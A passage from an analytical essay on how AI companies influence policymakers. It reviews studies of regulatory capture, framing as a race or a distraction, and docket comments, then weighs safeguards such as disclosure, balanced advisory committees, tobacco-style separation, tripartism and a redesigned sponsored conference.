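Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks many governments have accepted what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" since 2022, the belief that dismantling safety oversight will make a country secure by helping it dominate AI. Officials fear that China or the United States will win, so they remove any safeguard that might slow their own companies. If every country does this, none gains a lead and all have weaker safeguards. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems, but he thinks they call for stronger rules.

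According to the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, company representatives regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI if it is to win an "AI arms race" with China. They also present safety and innovation as opposites, and say that regulation would damage open-source software, which they describe as a source of growth.

Officials may have believed much of this already. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), a study of political messages about AI from 2017 to 2019, describes a "remarkable bipartisan consensus" in Washington on the threat of losing to China. Schiff cites the White House science office, a congressional caucus and Eric Schmidt's commission, among others. The commission had six members from technology companies and venture capital, so even this early consensus was not wholly independent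 of industry.

On 11 February 2025, the day Vice President Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim damages for harm caused by AI. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, noted that the withdrawal came "on the heels of" the speech and asked whether the Commission was following the American agenda. The speech itself can hardly have caused a withdrawal announced the same day. The article also disputes the claim that rules explain Europe's weakness in technology, citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes American dominance to other differences, including capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and Europe's fragmented market.

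Events can also widen an agenda that talk of a race has narrowed. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that safety standards would no longer hold innovators back. Within a year the same body was preparing to review AI models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported, and the National Security Agency was using one to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Officials changed their minds because of a danger to national security, which people who talk of a race already take seriously. Evidence of bias in hiring software might not have had the same effect.

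### Safety science as an argument against law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use protective technology to limit what the law demands of them. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks that programmers had designed to get around copyright law, which Wu called a mechanism of avoidance. For example, an AI company might train a model on synthetic (computer-generated) data and argue that privacy law covers only data collected from people.

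Wu contrasted avoidance with mechanisms of change, by which he mainly meant lobbying for a more favourable law. Yew and Judge add technical work to that category, including safety tests and methods for training models to behave well. They compare this work to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a wildfire, with self-regulation as the controlled fire and binding law as the wildfire.

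Yew and Judge's best example concerns evaluations, the tests that show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In its safety policy, Anthropic describes these tests as giving "strong evidence" about a model's skills. But when California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told a federal agency in 2023 that the government should help this "nascent" science to mature. Yew and Judge think these two descriptions reinforce each other, because rigorous tests would justify trusting companies to police themselves, while the science's youth would justify the government paying for research and waiting to regulate.

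Amodei's position was not necessarily inconsistent, because a test can be good enough for a company to use as a warning about its own model but too unsettled to write into a statute. Yew and Judge want officials to ask how a safety measure also serves the company that offers it. They don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that companies are insincere about them.

Another of their examples, Google's 2021 request that the EU leave open-source software out of the AI Act, is weaker because Google got less than it asked for. The final law exempts open-source systems, but not if they are high-risk, are put to prohibited uses, or have special transparency duties.

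AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar argument. It treats agreements between the US AI Safety Institute and leading developers as evidence that companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead. Much of the industry then fought California's SB 1047, although the bill covered only the most advanced models. The state made safety frameworks compulsory the following year, which fits this argument less well, though it still let companies decide how much risk was too much.

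The three explanations make different predictions about official documents, and each has a case in its favour and one against it.

| Explanation | What official texts should look like if it is right | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms | Extreme risks remain while discrimination, privacy and work fade | The EU code's four compulsory risks | The states' lawsuits over chatbots and children |
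| Talk of a race crowds out safety | Investment and speed replace risks of every kind | The New Delhi summit's investment pledges | The American model reviews of 2026 |
| Safety science takes the place of binding law | Texts mention the risks but leave the remedy voluntary | The commitments that companies made in Seoul | Fines under California's SB 53 |

Since anyone could support a favourite explanation by choosing the right case, studies that gather evidence systematically are worth having, even with serious flaws.

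### What 17 interviews can establish

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The most common answers were agenda-setting (15 interviews), advocacy (13), academic capture (10) and information management (9). In academic capture, companies influence researchers, who then influence officials.

Several of the examples concern neglected risks. One interviewee said that companies hold workshops for policymakers to frame the question of which AI harms are "salient". An AI ethics researcher complained that officials hear a great deal about text and image generators and much less about police, military and surveillance uses. According to the researcher, when someone raises those uses, developers reply that they have nothing to do with such work. Other interviewees described companies steering discussion towards engineering details that civil society groups find hard to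 follow. One compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

The interviewers probably raised the counts by showing each interviewee a table of mechanisms and asking which were most relevant to AI policy. People recognise more items on a list than they think of unprompted, and agenda-setting is one of the broadest items on this one. The choice of interviewees matters too. Ten of the interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation, five were with researchers, and two were with a current and a former congressional staffer. Wei and colleagues approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Many of the interviewees therefore compete with companies for officials' attention. They are well placed to notice when they lose that competition, but they can't easily judge how often officials would have ignored them anyway.

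Even so, most of them did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They would have struggled to agree on a test for capture, because between them they named 14 different goals that regulation should serve.

The interviews give little support to the charge about licensing. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One, an economist, said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most rivals out. A former congressional staffer described a milder version of Stigler's theory, in which large companies want the law to require what they already do so that competitors have to spend as much.

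None of the experts interviewed suggested that officials identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described among bank regulators. But status came up in seven interviews, including in comments about politicians who like to be seen with a "cool tech CEO". The interviews predate the fight over SB 1047 and the second Trump administration, and experts might well answer differently now.

### Counting capture in news stories

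Birhane and colleagues tried to measure influence using news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and private meetings to "ethics washing" and governments adopting an industry's framing, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles.

The team drew 25 of the articles at random from about 100 stories on regulation and capture that researchers had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods: around the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, around the Seoul summit, and around the Paris summit. The Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three around Paris.

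This increase could reflect growing industry influence, but there are other possible explanations. Donald Trump had just returned to office with several technology executives among his supporters, so reporters had more to write about. The samples are also small, with 33 articles for Paris and 16 for Seoul.

The results depended heavily on how the articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-picked stories but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Neither set can show how common these practices are. The hand-picked set makes lobbying look very common, while Reuters may rarely mention it because it is routine. The team also filtered the Reuters stories by title, keeping those with words such as "antitrust", "regulat" and the names of large companies. That may partly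 explain why disregard for existing law was among the most common findings.

Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the other 35. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion, which is reasonable for difficult material. But since two members of the same team often disagreed, an outside team might well arrive at a total far from 249.

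Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. For instance, a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily changed any policy. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but they say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism affected a rule.

The study is more useful on the arguments that accompany industry influence. The team found such arguments in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 recurring types. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. None of the 11 types concerns extinction or catastrophe. This favours Abiri's account over the *Nature* editorial's, at least for what Reuters reported and a group of critical researchers noticed. It is not decisive, because the annotators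 were looking for arguments that justify weaker oversight, and warnings about catastrophe usually support stronger oversight.

### Who brings evidence to open consultations

If companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, as Wagner's theory of information capture holds, their public comments should contain a lot of it. Tran and colleagues tested this prediction in November 2026 with 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files in which an agency collects responses to a proposal or a request for information.

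Software identified every source cited in each comment, and a statistical model adjusted for comment length. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Government bodies and trade associations also cited more than businesses. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a university between nine and ten. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

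So businesses were not overwhelming agencies with research that others lacked the means to match. Companies have called for "evidence-based" AI policy, but Tran and colleagues point out that these comments fit that demand poorly.

Information capture can also work through volume, which a comparison at equal length partly hides. Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group, and trade associations added to industry's total. The associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did. An agency that hears from both a company and its association therefore gets the company's experience and a legal argument from people who want the same thing. A firm's own test results may contain no citations, even though they could be the most technical material in the file.

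Of 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of all self-citations. These 38 included civil society groups, universities and trade associations as well as businesses. A regulator worried about one-sided evidence would do better to look at them than at industry as a whole.

The study did not measure what the comments achieved. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, so a company may not need many citations to get the result it wants. They also describe Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

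None of this is direct evidence about closed meetings. Agencies publish most comments, so a company knows that rivals, journalists and researchers may read what it writes, while at a private dinner it can make a claim that nobody will check. A company with good access to officials may also see little reason to spend weeks on a heavily documented comment. Thinly documented comments could therefore mean that industry has less influence than critics suppose, or that it uses its influence elsewhere. Researchers would have to compare a company's published comments with what it said in closed meetings to tell which is true.

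### Experiments on fear and attention

The distraction argument depends on the claim that people who worry about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that saw none. Depending on the group, the headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. Everyone then rated different outcomes, including how likely and how serious they would be.

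Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the February experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

The May experiment came closest to showing that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. People who had read the headlines rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have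 been chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes said that people can discuss long-term risks without automatically becoming less alert to present ones.

The ratings don't reflect officials' limited time and staff, though. A participant can rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, but a committee with six hearings a year or an agency with 20 staff cannot give both top priority. The experiments also tested five headlines, read once, whereas an official may hear the same themes at conferences for years. A review of research on how people perceive AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open how institutions set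 agendas and divide funding and regulatory attention.

Officials do not always take up the public's concerns either. Schiff's study compared about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public talked more about AI in general, or about its economic promise, Congress tended to follow, but public attention to ethical questions did not predict later attention in Congress. Ethics still came up in 28 per cent of members' messages about AI, compared with 5 per cent of the public's, so members seem to have got the subject from somewhere else. The messages date from before ChatGPT, and tweets are weak evidence of what a legislator will work on. Even so, we cannot assume from a survey showing that voters still worry about bias that their representatives will too.

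### The study of officials that is missing

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment with an AI think tank in which they emailed about 7,300 American state legislators (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, and each invited the legislator to a webinar. The emails' themes also varied at random. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

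*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports an experiment in which stories raised legislators' engagement by 34 per cent, and expert information raised it by 28 per cent, compared with an email that only introduced the think tank. Legislators responded to ethical themes as readily as to economic ones. So if forums for legislators mostly discuss competition, the convenor's or funder's choice of topic is a likelier explanation than legislators' refusal to attend for anything else.

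Engagement here meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. The experiment did not measure what legislators cared about before the email or after the event. No study described so far has measured officials' priorities before and after an AI forum and compared them with those of similar officials who did not attend.

Such a study is feasible. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment that randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. The briefings covered 16 bills and about 75 legislators, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed Zelizer. An AI forum with more applicants than places could choose attendees by lottery. This would allow a cleaner comparison than order of application, which made the study of Manne's judges possible.

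Before the draw for forum places, every applicant would divide 100 points among ten AI risks, including some that the forum would not discuss. Because the total is fixed, giving more points to one risk would leave fewer for the others, a trade-off that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require. Applicants would repeat this a month later and a year later, whether or not they had won a place.

The number of officials needed is moderate. Suppose they give discrimination 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 5 points. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, each group needs

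n = 2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 5² ≈ 141

officials. The first round of answers reduces this number, because much of the variation between officials was there before the forum. If an official's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the requirement by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and about 72 in each group will do. The state legislators' working group on AI had more than 200 members.

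Officials might give discrimination fewer points because they had learned that the problem was smaller than they thought, so a fall would not prove that the forum had narrowed their view for the worse. The researchers could ask officials for their reasons, test their knowledge of each risk, and check whether those who changed their minds could point to any evidence. They should also track what officials did, such as the hearings they called and the questions they put in consultations, since people may give researchers answers that sound respectable. Officials who attend will also talk to colleagues who didn't, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

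Convenors may be reluctant to test their events, because a sponsor that believes its event is educational has little to gain from a test it could fail. A university or parliament could study its own event first, but the results might not apply to a company-funded forum. The best comparison would give officials the same subject and amount of time at two events with different funders.

The questionnaire would need to cover remedies as well as risks, because Yew and Judge's argument is mostly about remedies. An official could leave a forum as worried about cyberattacks as before but newly convinced that a voluntary framework will deal with them.

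## Rules that could keep the information and limit the influence

Governments that want safeguards now cannot wait for a study of AI forums, so they must rely on evidence from tobacco control, environmental policy and psychology experiments. Most proposals aim to keep the knowledge that companies bring while making it harder for a sponsor to choose the subject or avoid rebuttal. People have found ways around most safeguards, and all of them have drawbacks.

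### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. In the Crawford-Sobel model, a regulator who knows an adviser's bias can allow for it, but people in experiments do this poorly.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar. Some students acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and received an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the results.

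| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

When estimators knew about the conflict of interest, advisers inflated their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but not enough to make up for this, and their errors grew. Their average guess was nearly correct only because people tended to undervalue the jars, which happened to offset the inflated advice. A second experiment used houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000, which participants could judge better. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average without disclosing the conflict and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Estimators again earned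 less with disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, looked for the reasons. Some advisers exaggerated more because they expected the other person to discount their advice. People also thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had been warned.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which some advisers gained if the person they advised chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people who received bad advice, 52 per cent followed it when the adviser hid the conflict and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. People told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would imply the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the warning came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or after a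 delay, but an official sitting beside a sponsor at dinner has none of these protections.

Disclosure did improve advice in three studies cited by Sah and Feiler (2020). In one of them, people could punish biased advisers. Officials who meet the same companies every year also have some power to punish bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. But a company's policy staff may believe everything they tell a regulator.

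These experiments are a reason to aim disclosure at outsiders. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure of other kinds of information has helped, it has more often changed the behaviour of those who must disclose than of those who read it. A sponsor may drop the safari if its cost will appear in a newspaper. Publishing dated drafts would be even more useful. Outsiders could compare Workday's model bill with Connecticut's only because a reporter obtained a confidential copy. Requiring legislators to publish any outside text they work from would make such comparisons routine.

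Companies could get around that rule by making their suggestions by phone. Cain found that people will avoid the conditions that trigger disclosure even when they lose something by doing so. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, though one said that American laws on lobbying and foreign agents work because the government enforces them strictly.

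### Balanced panels and open meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to panels that the American president or a federal agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Each must file a charter that states its task, announce its meetings, generally hold them in public and let people inspect its records. Its membership must also be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", which could supply the opposed adviser who makes advice more informative in Krishna and Morgan's model. The rules on meetings and records let critics see a text before it is final.

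The act has wide exemptions. It does not cover a group that the executive branch does not manage or control, a group that meets only to exchange facts or give individual advice, or a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee. If an agency asks ten AI executives to agree on recommendations, it has probably created an advisory committee. If it asks each of them for a personal opinion, it probably has not, even if all ten say the same thing. The act also does not cover conferences that companies run themselves, which are the meetings they control most.

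A case about climate policy tested the exemption for exchanging facts. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers to write a report questioning mainstream climate science. They met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a news report on the case. The Environmental Protection Agency then cited their work 22 times in a proposal to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, according to *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) by the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups that sued.

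In September 2025 a federal judge found that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the Department of Energy's climate working group but refused to issue an emergency order against it, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). He later gave the department two weeks to hand over the group's records (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). In January 2026 he declared that the department had broken the law, and rejected the argument that the group had only exchanged facts. The records include emails in which political appointees told the researchers which legal question to address. They became available only after the group's report had been used in the proposal.

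A lawsuit over a Pentagon panel on military technology, including AI, is now testing the act. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to recommend weapons and technologies for future wars. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both run companies that sell to the military. Three watchdog groups sued in November. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the panel has no charter, meets behind closed doors and has no members who would raise the risks of relying on AI in war. The Pentagon says that MITRE, a non-profit contractor, applies conflict-of-interest safeguards, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) says he thinks the Pentagon wants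 the panel to look like "some kind of contractor-like service". If a court accepted that description, other agencies could also run panels through contractors. The panel's final recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, perhaps before any ruling.

A requirement of balance is also easy to satisfy on paper. President Trump's order re-establishing his council of science advisers requires members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise" (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026). Yet 12 of the first 13 appointees were technology executives, according to Scientific American. A stricter rule would name the groups that need a seat, such as workers or consumers, and let their own organisations choose their representatives.

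An administration can also consult fewer committees. The Federation of American Scientists says that an order during Trump's first term led to far fewer advisory meetings and that committee membership fell by 14 per cent. Officials still need advice when a committee closes, and they may get it from whoever can reach them by telephone.

### Keeping the industry at a distance

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco-control treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and openly. Governments should also refuse partnerships, voluntary codes offered in place of law, and industry help with drafting. Under similar rules for AI, governments could not have accepted the Seoul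 commitments, and the EU could not have written its code of practice with developers in special workshops.

Compliance with Article 5.3 is patchy. The 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaign groups compile from public evidence, found interference in all 90 countries it covered. These groups have reason to look hard for interference, and the index cannot show how much there would have been without the treaty. Companies can also work through intermediaries. In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and the World Health Organization warned governments not to work with the foundation.

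Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty may also forbid less than it seems to. EU law requires cigarette emissions to be measured with methods from an international standards body in which tobacco companies take part. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that this broke the treaty. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article is meant to stop the industry's interests from influencing policy but does not bar all industry participation in making rules. An AI rule with the same wording would probably not keep companies off the committee that writes Europe's AI standards.

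Keeping regulators separate from industry is harder for AI than for tobacco. A laboratory can buy cigarettes and test them without the manufacturer's help, but only a developer has the unreleased model, the training data and the internal record of what went wrong. The 2008 guidelines also rest on the view that tobacco companies' interests and public health can never be reconciled. That view fits AI less well, because most governments want people to use AI and some developers want some rules, as Anthropic did when it supported California's SB 53.

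Birhane and colleagues draw on the advice of the tobacco scholar Kelley Lee, who calls for separation between public and private interests, binding rules for meetings between government and industry, and protection of academic research from company influence. They also cite the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which recommends bringing in a wider range of participants. Unlike Lee's approach, this lets companies keep taking part. Birhane and colleagues want declarations of interest in rule-making and at research conferences, along with independent audits of AI systems. They think such safeguards are hard to introduce once an industry has great influence, so they put much of their hope in lawsuits, unions and public campaigns, though they admit that similar efforts against tobacco, drug and oil companies often fell short.

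A narrower rule could keep companies out of particular decisions while still letting them talk to officials. Developers would explain how their systems work and which tests find faults, since they are fairly credible on those subjects. They would have no say in which harms a regulator studies, how much risk is acceptable or who writes the first draft. The line between advice and decisions is not always clear, because the choice of a test can determine how much risk the law allows.

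### A rival with the regulator's files

In the early 1990s the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed what they called tripartism. It gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and a company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

Ayres and Braithwaite start from the advantages of cooperation. A company that trusts its regulator will report problems early, and a regulator that trusts the company can save its inspectors for worse offenders. But when a regulator stops punishing a company, it is hard to tell whether the regulator trusts the company or has been won over by it. Under tripartism, the company gains little by winning over the regulator alone, since a public interest group can read the same file and sue. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted rival groups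 to be able to compete for that group's seat, so that a company could not protect itself by befriending whoever held it.

For the EU's code of practice, this would have put a consumer or civil rights group in the workshops for developers. The group would have heard any request to drop discrimination from the compulsory list, and could have answered it before the third draft. Sharing trade secrets and dangerous technical details with an outside group is a difficulty, which a regulator could reduce by admitting one representative under a duty of confidentiality. Ayres and Braithwaite also accepted that a zealous group might insist on punishment even when a company cooperates, which would lead companies to stop reporting problems.

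A seat does little for a group that cannot afford to send anyone. Since the 1980s, California's utility regulator has let groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a decision claim their costs, which utility customers ultimately pay. Because the money arrives afterwards, the system suits established groups with lawyers and savings. The EU pays in advance for ANEC, an association that represents consumers on standards committees. Public money makes a group dependent on the government, which can cut off funding if the group annoys it. A company can also fund a group, as Florida Power and Light did with a civil rights organisation.

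Wei and colleagues also recommend giving people outside industry more access, especially before a law is drafted. One of their interviewees called that stage "potentially the most important" because it determines what the draft looks like. They warn, however, that wider participation slows policymaking, which matters because AI models change within months.

### Public testing and money that donors do not direct

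The first remedy Wei and colleagues propose is building expertise in government and civil society. They suggest full funding for NIST (the American standards agency), publicly owned computing for AI research, and better pay and careers for regulators. They would also train staff in government ethics offices, who often know too little about AI companies to judge a conflict of interest.

Testing by public bodies makes it harder for companies to make misleading claims about their models. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies to give it access, but the EU's AI Act gives the Commission legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, so a developer cannot end an inquiry by withdrawing its cooperation. The results also need to be public, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the government found nothing wrong or found a problem and let it pass.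 In the United States, a watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

Companies could pay for independent research through a pooled fund that they do not direct. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980, with about half its core funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from motor vehicle makers. An independent board chooses the research. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked air pollution to early death. The institute hired new researchers to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main finding. This is one well-known success, but it shows that research funded this way can reach conclusions that some of the funders do not welcome.

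Pooling donations does not by itself separate donors from the posts they fund. Schmidt Futures gave through a pooled fund, and an official still linked its money to one person's post. A stronger fund would fix each donor's contribution for several years, keep donors from learning which project or salary their money supports, and bar them from setting conditions. Even compulsory fees can give companies influence. American drug companies pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and every five years the agency negotiates its performance goals with them.

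### When strict rules push contact out of sight

The main objection to all these rules is that companies and officials will respond by meeting privately, which would make influence harder to trace, or by not meeting at all, which would leave officials ignorant. Private meetings are a plausible response because exemptions in the American advisory committee law let an agency avoid the paperwork by asking for individual opinions. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had been to "dinners where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition".

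Rules are harder to escape when they apply to an official rather than to a type of meeting. If a senior regulator must record every substantial conversation with a company about a pending rule, the duty applies whether they talk on a panel, at a dinner or on a beach. Since 2025 the European Commission has required its managers to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists. Minutes can reveal little, and officials can leave things out, but a deliberate omission is a breach that can be punished.

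Some confidential contact is worth protecting. A developer that has just found a dangerous flaw should be able to tell a regulator before it tells the public. The regulator can publish the date, the subject and the attendees' names, and release the details once the developer has fixed the flaw. Wei and colleagues similarly point out that governments have to weigh limits on moving between government and industry against their need for people who understand the technology.

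### A two-day conference, redesigned

Suppose five AI companies want to pay for a conference where 60 regulators from several countries will discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Usually, the companies would buy sponsorship tiers, suggest speakers and invite the guests to dinner. The redesign below still uses the companies' funding and includes their engineers.

| Decision | Redesigned rule | Sign of narrowing it addresses |
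|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each company gives the same amount to a university host before a programme exists, with no tiers or extra seats | Sponsors choose the subjects |
| Who sets the agenda | Three months ahead, the regulators send in the problems they want to discuss, and the host publishes the list | Problems disappear without a reason |
| Who chairs | A regulator and an academic without company funding share the chair | One side decides what counts as agreed |
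| Who speaks | A paid critic answers each company speaker and has equal time | Advisers all want the same thing |
| What speakers must supply | Data and methods, four weeks ahead | Nobody can check the claims |
| Who drafts afterwards | The host offers research help on any problem on the list | Free labour goes only to subjects that companies like |
| Who publishes | The host releases payments, attendance, slides and any proposed legal text, and reviews the main claims after six months | Views survive contrary evidence |

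Suppose the event costs $300,000, so each company pays $60,000. Travel and rooms for the regulators cost $90,000, or $1,500 per regulator. The venue, meals and staff cost $110,000, and publishing the records and checking the claims costs another $40,000. The remaining $60,000, a fifth of the budget, goes to 12 critics who may tell the regulators that the sponsors are wrong. Each critic receives $5,000, enough for about a week of reading and preparation.

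On the first day, each company speaker gets 20 minutes, the critic gets 20 and the regulators ask questions for 40. Experiments suggest the critic has to appear alongside the company speakers. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice only when both opinions arrived together, each adviser's interests were plain and the biased advice was clearly biased. The host, not the speaker, tells the regulators who pays whom, because people feel less pressure to be polite when the warning comes from a third party.

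The second morning includes a closed session in which developers can describe failures in their own products. The host publishes the subject and the names of those present. After lunch the companies and critics leave, and the regulators review their original list of problems alone. They publish which problems they would now move up or down and why, so that if they drop one, outsiders can judge whether they learned something or just stopped hearing about it. Nobody commits to a policy until they are back in their own offices.

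The redesign has weak points. The host may choose gentle critics because it wants the companies to pay again next year, so the companies should commit to three years of funding, and consumer and labour groups should nominate half the critics. No rule can stop engineers and regulators from becoming friends over coffee, and some of those friendships will be useful. The companies might also refuse to pay for an event they cannot steer, which would suggest that they had hoped to buy influence. The regulators' employers could then cover the whole cost for $5,000 a head.
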